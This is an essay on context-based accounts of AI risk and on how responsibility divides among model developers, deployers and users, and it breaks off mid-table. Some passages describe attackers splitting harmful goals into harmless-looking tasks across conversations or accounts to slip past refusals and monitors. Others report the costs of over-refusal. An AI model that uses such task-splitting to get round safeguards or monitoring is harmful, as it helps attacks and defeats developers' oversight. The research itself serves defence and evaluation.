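# Context-based accounts of AI risk and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users

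## The parties, the layers and the meanings of responsibility

A context-based account of AI risk holds that the danger of an AI model depends largely on where, how and by whom it is used. The view has developed mostly around large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and used for tasks as varied as writing software and answering health questions. A hospital and a fraudster may use the same model, and the company that trained it will often be unable to tell them apart. If much of the risk arises from use, it is natural to think that some of the responsibility does too. People disagree about how much of it belongs to the developer of the model, the organisation that deployed it or the person who used it. The view can be called contextualism about AI risk, but it is unrelated to contextualism in the philosophy of language, which holds that the meaning of what someone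 says varies with the setting.

### Two strengths of the claim

*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes two claims of quite different strength. The weak thesis is that safety depends "to a large extent on the context and the environment" of deployment, so the same model poses different risks in different settings. The strong thesis is that one must specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". On the strong thesis, asking whether a model is safe without specifying a context is like asking whether a plank is long enough without saying what it is for.

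Let r(m, c) be the risk of model m in context c. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as set out by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, both of which can change with c. The weak thesis is that r varies a good deal with c, and the strong thesis is that no quantity r(m) exists at all. The weak thesis does not entail the strong one, because one can still define the worst value of r over all plausible contexts, or its average given a forecast of how people will use the model. Testers have produced findings of roughly this sort, which cover a range of contexts without specifying one. A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with showing that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already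 dangerously capable on its own.

That post starts with the example of a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a load, a length of time and a range of temperatures, and the rod then passes or fails for a given application. Language models have no such specification. The post concludes that a publicly released model is unsafe if it has no clear statement of what it is safe for and has not been tested against a relevant standard. Narayanan and Kapoor use the importance of context to argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, while the post uses much the same premise to argue that the developer has to state the context. Another commenter objected that a car with the rod in it is exactly as safe whether or not a standard exists. That seems right, because a standard gives engineers a reason to rely on the rod but doesn't change the rod itself.

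Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the strong thesis everywhere either. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents and bias. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also set aside over-reliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. A health chatbot belongs in that class. In practice, they defend something like the weak thesis together with a strong presumption about misuse.

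*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that people should intervene sometimes in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment. This is compatible with the weak thesis, because a risk can vary with context and still be easiest to reduce in training. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the example of models that reproduce sensitive training data, where one fix upstream (near the training) is more reliable than overlapping safeguards from every firm downstream (near the use). EU lawmakers seem to have taken a similar middle position. Recital 5 of the *AI Act* ties risk to the circumstances of an AI system's application and use, but the Act also recognises a "systemic risk" specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

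### One chatbot and its layers

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it through an interface, so that other firms' software can send the model text and get text back. A second company, the chatbot firm, uses the model to build a health assistant. A clinic offers the assistant to its patients, and a patient asks it about her new tablets.

Users interact with an AI system, never with the bare model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that the border between model and system is often ambiguous. They propose defining a model as trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, plus the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration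 that connects the parts. They classify each part by asking whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

The chatbot firm's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, contain no trained parameters and so are not part of the model. Neither are the database of medicine leaflets that the assistant searches and the setting that controls how random its wording is. But if the firm trains a small add-on set of parameters on medical dialogues, the add-on counts as part of the model, and the firm has altered what the developer supplied. Filters are harder to classify because a list of banned words has no parameters, while a trained classifier that screens answers does. The names developers give their documents don't help much in drawing the line either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Google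 DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering at the level of the product. For Sun and colleagues, the boundary of the model matters only to the extent that it matches who controls what.

### What each party decides, knows and can change

The model developer chooses the training data and the behaviour that training rewards, including which medical questions the model declines. It knows the model's limits and many of its past failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer does not know how its customers will use the model. The developer can retrain the model for everyone, or monitor traffic and close individual accounts.

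A developer's training choices may affect how patients deal with their physicians. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave patients access to a health chatbot at random and tracked their interactions with physicians. Patients with access reported lower satisfaction, less smooth communication with physicians and less intention to follow medical advice. The chatbot had its effect by changing what patients knew and what they asked for, and the paper attributes the direction of the change to defensive guardrails from training. The aims of a developer who trains for caution may differ from those of the health system.

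The chatbot firm writes the system prompt, picks the documents that the assistant searches and decides what happens when a component breaks. It knows that the product is for patients, which the model developer may not know. But Reed and colleagues note that firms in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The chatbot firm may also find it hard to switch models, because an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to move to another (*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025). *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) gives an example that fits this layer, in which a system ordinarily uses a medical model for certain inputs but silently falls back to a generic one when that model is unavailable.

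The clinic decides whether to offer the assistant at all, to which patients, and whether a nurse reads the conversations. It knows its patients and its own routines. It cannot rewrite the software, but it can negotiate with the chatbot firm, requiring it to show clearly when the assistant is running without the medical model and asking for the name and version of every model in use so that the clinic can watch for reports of problems. The patient knows her symptoms and what she left out of her question, and she decides whether to act on the answer. She does not see the system prompt or the model's version, and she probably lacks the training to spot a wrong answer.

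Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in such a chain has the complete picture, and that some risks come from the combination of parts rather than any single party's decision. Suppose the generic model puts its warnings at the end of long answers, and the chatbot firm, which tested only with the medical model, cuts every answer off at sixty words. Neither choice looks dangerous by itself, but together they remove a warning about drowsiness on the evening of the fallback.

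The patient takes the tablets, drives to work and hits a cyclist. The cyclist is a third party, who did not build, offer or use the assistant. Recital 13 of the AI Act, as given on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13* page, states that use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer. How often it does is an empirical question. *Directional AI Advice* tested for one such effect, on patients who did not have the chatbot but whose physicians had been seeing patients who did, and found no difference in clinical outcomes.

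### Provider and deployer in EU law

The AI Act has its own names for some of these parties. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. The consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse reprints in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps both definitions. It also keeps Article 2(10), under which the Act does not apply to the obligations of people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes. The patient is therefore a user but not a deployer, and the clinic is the deployer. (Reed and colleagues, who find the Act's terms unhelpful, call the chatbot firm the deployer and the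 clinic a professional user.)

Who holds which role depends on the arrangement, and one firm may hold several.

| Arrangement | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot firm sells the assistant under its own name and the clinic offers it | Model developer | Chatbot firm | Clinic |
| The clinic commissions the assistant and offers it under the clinic's name | Model developer | Clinic | Clinic |
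| A doctor uses the model developer's own app at work | Model developer | Model developer | Doctor or clinic, depending on whose authority governs the use |
| A patient uses the same app at home | Model developer | Model developer | Not the patient |

The law firm Härting, in *Provider or deployer*, stresses that a company's role is determined separately for each system, so a business can be the provider of its customer-service bot and the deployer of a recruitment tool it bought. A party with several roles must meet the duties of each, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 83* page. Roles can also change after the sale. If a clinic gave a general-purpose assistant a new purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, the clinic would become its provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains this change of role as a way to make accountability follow control.

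### Four senses of "responsible"

None of this settles who is responsible for the cyclist's injury, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four of them: having caused a harm, having a duty because of one's role, being morally responsible, and being legally liable, which in a case like this mostly means owing compensation.

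Causing is the least demanding sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues recommend a test under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The patient's driving, the sixty-word limit, the silent fallback and the clinic's decision to offer the assistant all meet this test. So does the chatbot's answer, although the chatbot cannot owe anything or deserve blame.

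A duty is a forward-looking responsibility. The clinic had a duty to check the tools it gave its patients before anything went wrong, and it would have had that duty even if nothing ever went wrong. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the party's other duties. A duty to read four hundred conversations in a shift, for example, is not achievable for a nurse.

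Blame requires more. The party must have been a cause of the harm, been able to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a standard of care. If an engineer at the chatbot firm reported the fallback and the managers chose not to tell the clinic, which had asked, the managers deserve blame. The clinic fulfilled its duty. The patient was the most immediate human cause of the collision, but if she felt well and had no warning, she did nothing blameworthy. In other versions of the story, no one meets all the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

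Compensation follows legal rules that depend only partly on blame. The usual route in common-law countries is a negligence claim, in which the cyclist must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury within the scope of that duty. Strict product liability does not depend on fault, so the chatbot firm might have to pay compensation if its assistant was defective, even if nobody at the firm could have known about the fallback. If a nurse at the clinic was negligent, the clinic may have to pay as her employer, however careful its managers were. This last rule does not quite fit the scheme of Porter and colleagues, who treat causing a harm as necessary for liability, because the employer pays for harm the employee caused.

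When people confuse these senses of responsibility, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Porter and colleagues describe the clinician as a possible "liability sink" because she is the final safeguard after a long series of other people's design decisions and is often the easiest person to sue. She has a duty to catch errors, but whether she deserves blame for missing one depends on whether she had the time and information to catch it. Porter and colleagues cite one healthcare study that proposes limiting deployment to tools that present information without recommending a treatment, until lawmakers have revised product liability for AI.

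## Why a model may lack the context to judge misuse

Everyone in the clinic's chain was honest, and the cyclist's injury came from parts that worked badly together. In cases of misuse, one party intends something harmful or forbidden and has a reason to hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) focus mainly on these cases. They think a model often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, however well its developer has trained it, because the difference depends on facts the model doesn't have.

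### The argument and its three examples

The argument has four premises.

1. Many harmful uses of a model need only output that is harmless in itself.
2. What makes such a use harmful lies outside the prompt, in things the user knows and the model does not.
3. A model that sees only the prompt must treat everyone who sends that prompt alike, so it has to refuse all of them or none of them.
4. For most prompts of this kind, refusing everyone would cost too much legitimate use.

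If all four premises hold, defences against misuse must be mostly outside the model. The premise about treating identical prompts alike is nearly a matter of logic. A model's answer depends on its input and some randomness, so if two people send the same text, their answers will differ only by chance, if at all. The premises about harmless output and missing facts are empirical, and may hold for some kinds of misuse but not others.

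*Safety*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It states that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself, because harm occurs only when the software interacts with its environment. This is true almost by definition, and would hold even for a model that knew everything about its user. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on models lacking information, so it could weaken as models get more.

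The clearest example in *AI safety is not a model property* is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may mention a close project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. A real colleague might send the same words. The malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the person requesting the email does not have to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

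The essay's disinformation example makes the generous assumption that a developer has trained a model never to state anything false. A propagandist could still ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading framing afterwards. Research cited in the essay found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false material did.

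In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a would-be bioterrorist. They argued that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. They said most questions that come up in such work are about biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. The premises fit bioterrorism less well than phishing, because a model could refuse the few questions that are specific to weapons and answer the rest. That would make an attack harder but not impossible.

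The essay counts some non-malicious uses as misuse, such as a student getting a model to do homework when nothing shows the model that it is homework. Besides child sexual abuse material, the essay makes an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised, where the output is the problem whatever the user does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor at first also listed intimate images made without consent as an exception. They changed their minds when a reader pointed out that the model has no way to determine whether the person pictured consented, which makes these images an example of the model lacking context. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all requests for nude images, because the drawbacks are much smaller than those of refusing all requests to write emails.

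### The phishing case in numbers

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests for help with an email comes from a phisher, and that some feature of the text, such as an urgent deadline next to a link, is twice as common in malicious requests as in innocent ones. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the odds of malice after seeing the feature are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more common the feature is in malicious requests:

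(1 / 9,999) × 2 ≈ 1 / 5,000

If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and a feature appears in 40% of those and 20% of the innocent ones, then seeing the feature raises the chance of malice from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. A model that refuses whenever it sees the feature will stop 40 phishing emails and turn away about 200,000 honest users.

Now suppose the company looks at the account instead of the text. One account has asked for emails in the names of forty different banks, and this pattern is 1,000 times as common behind malicious requests as behind innocent ones. The odds become 1,000 / 9,999, and the chance of malice is about 9%. That is too low to justify closing accounts automatically, but it is probably high enough to decide which accounts a person should examine. If the reviewer then finds independent evidence that is 20 times as common among phishers, such as a complaint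 from a recipient, the chance rises to about two in three. These results depend mostly on the ratio of 1,000, and a phisher who knows about the signal will try to avoid it.

The same arithmetic shows when a blanket refusal makes sense. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the harm that refusing a malicious request prevents, and B the loss to an honest user whom the model refuses. Refusing is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when

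H / B > (1 − p) / p

With the textual feature alone, refusal is justified only if H, the harm prevented by refusing a malicious user, is about 5,000 times B, the benefit lost by refusing an honest one. With the account-level signal, H has to be 10 times B. H is small for emails, because a phisher can write the email without the model. B is small for nude images, and H could be enormous for help with a biological weapon. A model that must refuse everyone or no one should therefore sometimes refuse everyone. The argument from missing context leads to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion only when the harm that a refusal prevents is modest compared with what honest users lose.

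### Marginal risk and the other recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend putting defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, this means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, adds browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. They treat jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as a separate problem. Developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but a phisher can ask for a business email without breaking any rule.

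Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Because any model can be misused, they want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because developers have a reason not to find out how much their models could help hackers. A developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something useful to hackers.

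The remaining recommendation is to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Both sides of the subtraction take existing defences into account. H in the inequality above is also marginal, since it excludes harm the attacker would have done anyway. In 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues used their framework to assess open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found little added risk in automated detection of software flaws but a substantial marginal risk for intimate images made without consent, so the framework does not always favour release.

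A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carries the 2024 essay, objected to using the internet as the baseline for a model's risk. The reader argued that a developer may still need to act even if its model tells users little they could not find online, because otherwise every new product could be as unsafe as whatever is already possible. This seems right about what a careful company should do. It is less persuasive about bans, since a ban that leaves attackers with equally good tools prevents very little.

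The baseline for measuring marginal risk also rises with each release. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total rises by 63%. To track the total, regulators could measure risk against a fixed date as well as against the latest rival model.

### Hacking and biology since 2024

The low figure for hacking is out of date for the strongest models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations, among them Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The announcement described thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model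 turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them. This difference matters for the comparison with 2024 because the earlier framework looked at detection, and only in open models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports one industry veteran's view that the real problem is fixing flaws rather than finding them. If so, a model's risk depends partly on context, specifically how quickly software companies and their customers install repairs.

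Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their emphasis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from 2026, they accept that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They think restricting access may help in the short run. But they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they would use those months to strengthen defences. They cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs find flaws by feeding other software huge numbers of odd inputs. They have outperformed people for years and anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. The comparison is useful, but a fuzzer finds crashes and leaves most of the work of building an attack to a person, and Mythos seems to have improved most at building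 attacks.

The same 2026 essay concedes that AI may lower some information barriers to biological attacks, whereas the 2024 essay stressed how much was already online. The 2026 essay's main claim is still that an attack depends on obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and applying tacit know-how, the skills people usually pick up by practice. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. It does not measure how much a current model helps with any of the three requirements. The argument is weakest on know-how, because a capable assistant, unlike a website with fixed instructions, can answer questions about a particular experiment as it goes wrong and might supply some of what an attacker lacks.

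### Replies in defence of acting on the model

O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, agreed with many of the essay's points in his May 2024 reply, but he wanted a mixture of safety measures, including some in the model. The inequality above suggests that one such measure, training the model to refuse, is attractive when the harm is severe and few honest people want the output.

*Position* (2026) recommends that developers limit what models can do by combining controls at three layers: the training data, the trained parameters, and filters around the finished system. Each layer fails in characteristic ways when developers rely on it alone. For instance, someone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters, so the other two layers matter more for open models.

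A law teacher who commented on the essay thought its title overstated the case. The teacher noted that people can put any technology to bad use, as they did with the aeroplanes of 11 September 2001 and the drugs of the opioid crisis, but that governments still regulate the properties of both so that they are safe in ordinary use, and perhaps in modestly negligent use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many criticisms of model-centred policy compelling, but it similarly notes that car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars, even when a contract or the law forbids such abuse.

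Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these rules are mostly about accidents, and that a well-built aeroplane is as useful to a hijacker as to anyone else. That is only partly true, because the reinforced cockpit doors that regulators required after 2001 are part of the aeroplane and make hijacking harder without any knowledge of who the passengers are. Removing certain dangerous knowledge from a model would make it safer in the same way. Another answer to missing context is to give the decision to someone who has the context, as with prescription drugs. A pharmacist doesn't have to guess from a customer's wording whether the customer is ill, because a physician has already examined them. Anthropic's list of 50 organisations for Mythos works rather like a prescription. The company was responding to a property of the model, its capabilities, but did so by choosing who could use it.

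Another commenter thought the essay conflated two claims: that model properties are not enough to ensure safety, and that they cannot make a model unsafe. The argument from missing context supports only the first. It does not apply to a model that does harm without anyone asking it to, a case covered in the later discussion of autonomous agents.

### Which premises still hold in 2026

Many harmful uses still need only harmless output, but the premise that the decisive facts lie outside the prompt is weaker now, because the assistants of 2026 often remember earlier conversations and can search the web, run programs and send messages. For example, an agent that writes an email and also builds the malicious web page it links to has seen what makes the email harmful.

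In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much missing context matters. They ran nine models as a simple agent with five tools on two harmful goals, one of which was to produce a phishing kit. Experts had split each goal into harmless-looking tasks. The agent received the tasks all in one prompt, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a fresh conversation with no record of the others. Across 1,080 runs, an AI judge counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of the listed components. The average success rate was 18.7% with everything in one prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across separate conversations. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the tasks were spread out.

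The models used context when they had it, and an attacker could double the average success rate by splitting the tasks to remove that context. Both findings are relevant to the 2024 argument, because a model with more context is a better judge of misuse, and a determined attacker can often decide how much context it gets. The effect varied widely between models, however, and splitting the tasks made no meaningful difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result also covers only two goals, a small sample of the ways to misuse a model.

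Developers could respond by giving models much more information about their users. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that this would make people less safe, because a model with broad access to personal data breaks the security principle of giving each component only the access it needs. An attacker who took control of such a model could steal a great deal of personal data.

A model can also give part of an answer or a different answer, so it doesn't have to choose between refusing everyone and refusing no one. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts for *OpenSafeIntent*. Each set contains benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of one task, with four rewordings of the ambiguous version. The researchers tested 20 models on these sets and sorted the answers to the ambiguous prompts by type.

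| Type of answer to an ambiguous prompt | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| A general answer that stays on the risky topic | 58% |
| A direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| A concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |

Vague answers did no better than direct ones, perhaps because a general account of how something fails can still point an attacker to the weak spot. Turning the request into a safer task did much better. For example, a model asked an ambiguous question about getting past a lock could explain how to choose a lock that resists picking. The comparison does not prove that this would work in every case, because models may do it mainly when the request makes it easy.

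The results for reworded requests are more awkward for developers. On average, models answered all five wordings of an ambiguous request safely in 53% of the sets, answered all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in 25%. A new wording gives the model no new information about who is asking, so missing context cannot explain why its behaviour changed. Some of the unsafe answers also came from models that could recognise the risk. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response was suitable, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. The percentages deserve some caution because the benchmark relies on an AI grader, whose harm scores for ambiguous prompts were further from the human average than a typical human rater's.

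*CyberDualEval* (2026) offers similar evidence for hacking. Its 1,290 requests cover 430 tasks in three phases: analysing a security flaw, demonstrating it and writing a working attack. The benchmark scores each answer by how much it reduces the work left for someone planning unauthorised use. Current models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests, even though much of the difference was visible in the request itself.

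A model can also ask the user for the missing context. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested what happens when users clarify what they want over several turns. Models became more useful but also less safe, to varying degrees. Qwen3-Next-80B was the most useful after users had explained a benign purpose, but its harmfulness rose four times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5's. But anyone can claim a benign purpose. If phishers say they are doing security training as often as real trainers do, then by the rule used above, the claim does not change the odds of malice. An explanation helps a model judge misuse only if it is harder for a liar to give than for an honest user, as with proof of employment.

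Refusing too much also does harm. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable, a model about as capable as Mythos, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Two security specialists writing for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, tried Fable on cybersecurity work and quickly ran into its restrictions, as did others in their field. Such restrictions turn away many people who would otherwise be finding and fixing flaws.

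### What the model cannot know and what the company can

According to the 2024 essay, a company may be able to recognize misuse that its model cannot, because accounts are easier to judge than single requests. An account may have made hundreds of queries, and an analyst can spend days reviewing them. The analyst can also work backwards from a past attack, for example by tracing a disinformation campaign to the account that produced the text. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ability to monitor queries a notable potential advantage of closed models, though they complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to tell how well monitoring worked.

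Isak and Dressman designed their detector, Magnet, for this level. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs, such as a page that captures passwords or a program that sends emails. Magnet then keeps a running list of the components each user has obtained across conversations. It raises an alarm when the list covers a set share of what some attack requires. Harmless conversations don't change the list, so an attacker cannot hide the components among ordinary requests. Because Magnet tracks what users have obtained rather than what they say they want, a cover story is of little use. However, a web developer might innocently collect several of the same components, which is one reason to have a person check the alarms. Magnet can also miss attacks that the experts did not think of.

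Ordinary monitors generally do well at spotting misuse within one agent's context, but an attacker can get around them by splitting the work across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who creates as many accounts as needed and has each one ask for a harmless-looking piece of the work, so that no single context reveals the misuse. To detect it, the company has to compare accounts and look for pieces that fit together.

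Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies watch accounts this closely. For *The Violation State* (2026), a small test of ChatGPT, researchers triggered copyright violations in more than 30 separate conversations and saw no warning and no extra scrutiny in later ones. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards work only within a conversation, but says slower checks on accounts may exist. Copyright violations are also mild, and OpenAI may well watch more closely for phishing or weapons. The paper points out that not tracking violations across conversations protects users' privacy and spares honest people a lasting mark against their accounts.

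The developer isn't always the company best placed to spot misuse. If the chatbot firm in the earlier example sends all its patients' questions through one account, the model developer sees a single large customer, and only the chatbot firm can tell one patient from another. If someone downloads an open model and runs it at home, no company can see how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover the chatbot firm's supplier and a business renting out an open model, but not the person at home.

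In the phishing case, a company unconnected to the model may hold the missing facts. The recipient's email provider can scan the attachment, check the link and notice that a thousand other customers received the same message, all without knowing whether an AI wrote the text. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that relying on such defences places a heavy burden on the rest of society, including everyone who can no longer treat a realistic photograph as evidence that something happened. They think developers should morally bear some of that burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but in 2024 they knew of no legal tool that would make developers do so.

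## Testing the model, the conversation and the deployment

People who test a model before its release don't know who will be asking, for what purpose, or what will happen to the answer. The model lacks the same information when it receives a prompt. Tests of a model alone can still show that it contains dangerous information, repeats private data from its training or does badly in some languages, and they let a developer compare versions. They can't show how often harm will follow, because that depends on what people do with the output.

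Developers recognised this problem early. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, states that "safety depends on the application". Its example is abusive language, which a chatbot should avoid but a translation model may have to reproduce to be accurate. If a product uses the same model to write answers and to screen them, that model may need to avoid abusive language and also be familiar enough with it to recognise it. The larger models in the Gopher family gave more abusive replies to abusive prompts and were also better at identifying abuse.

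When the researchers instructed the models with an opening text that described a respectful and polite conversation partner, abuse no longer increased with model size. The trained parameters had not changed, but the researchers had also adapted the test prompts to suit a conversation.

Rae and colleagues thought that many harms might be better addressed downstream, where developers can correct mistakes faster than by retraining an expensive model. But they considered this an empirical question for each harm, and thought training could address some, such as leaks of private information. They also accepted that a developer shares responsibility for ensuring that downstream protections exist.

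### False medical advice at three layers

Several of the same researchers later proposed a framework with three layers of testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). Capability tests examine a system's outputs and the technical parts that produce them. Human interaction tests examine what happens when people use the system. Systemic impact tests look for effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Each layer adds context, but testers can work on all three at once. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety tests that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023 and found that most were capability tests.

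False medical advice shows how much results can differ between layers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants worked through their scenarios with one of three language models. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

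The researchers tested the capability layer by giving each full scenario directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. They tested the interaction layer with participants who used the same models. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

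The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models' replies to participants included a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% when the models had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers studied closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models' replies had included one. The replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

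Tests without real users did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while participants using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests that this is because whoever wrote up the cases in a typical test has already decided which facts matter. Doctors work out which facts matter by taking a patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

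The trial is limited because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer assistants may be better at asking for the information they need, so the size of the gap could be quite different today. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with natural patient messages on later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the format still affected how often the models seemed to underestimate urgency.

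There is much less evidence at the systemic layer, about whether people get treatment late or hospitals fill up with patients who don't need them. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that the models made people overcautious. But with 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is nearly six percentage points, so the study could have missed a shift of one point, which would affect 100,000 people if ten million used an assistant. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct, but that study did not measure how many misdiagnoses or delays followed. The experiment described earlier, which gave some patients a health chatbot at random, came closer to measuring systemic effects because it also looked at clinical outcomes for their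 physicians' other patients.

### What sixteen benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general argument as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the behaviour of a system in use and M is the model's trained parameters. S is the scaffold (the instructions, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the setting, including the users, the task and any human oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model. One passes each patient's question straight to it, while the other has the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before answering. The two systems behave differently, but testing M alone cannot show this because M is the same in both.

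The formula shows that M does not determine B, but it does not show how much B varies with S and C. If B varied very little, testing the model would be enough in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore did two further studies.

The first was an audit of 16 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Two trained coders from outside the research team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction. A score of 2 meant the benchmark measured the aspect explicitly, and a score of 1 meant it covered the aspect partly or incidentally.

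| Aspect of interaction | Benchmarks scoring 2 | Benchmarks scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an incomplete request | 1 | 5 |
| Letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer | 0 | 1 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
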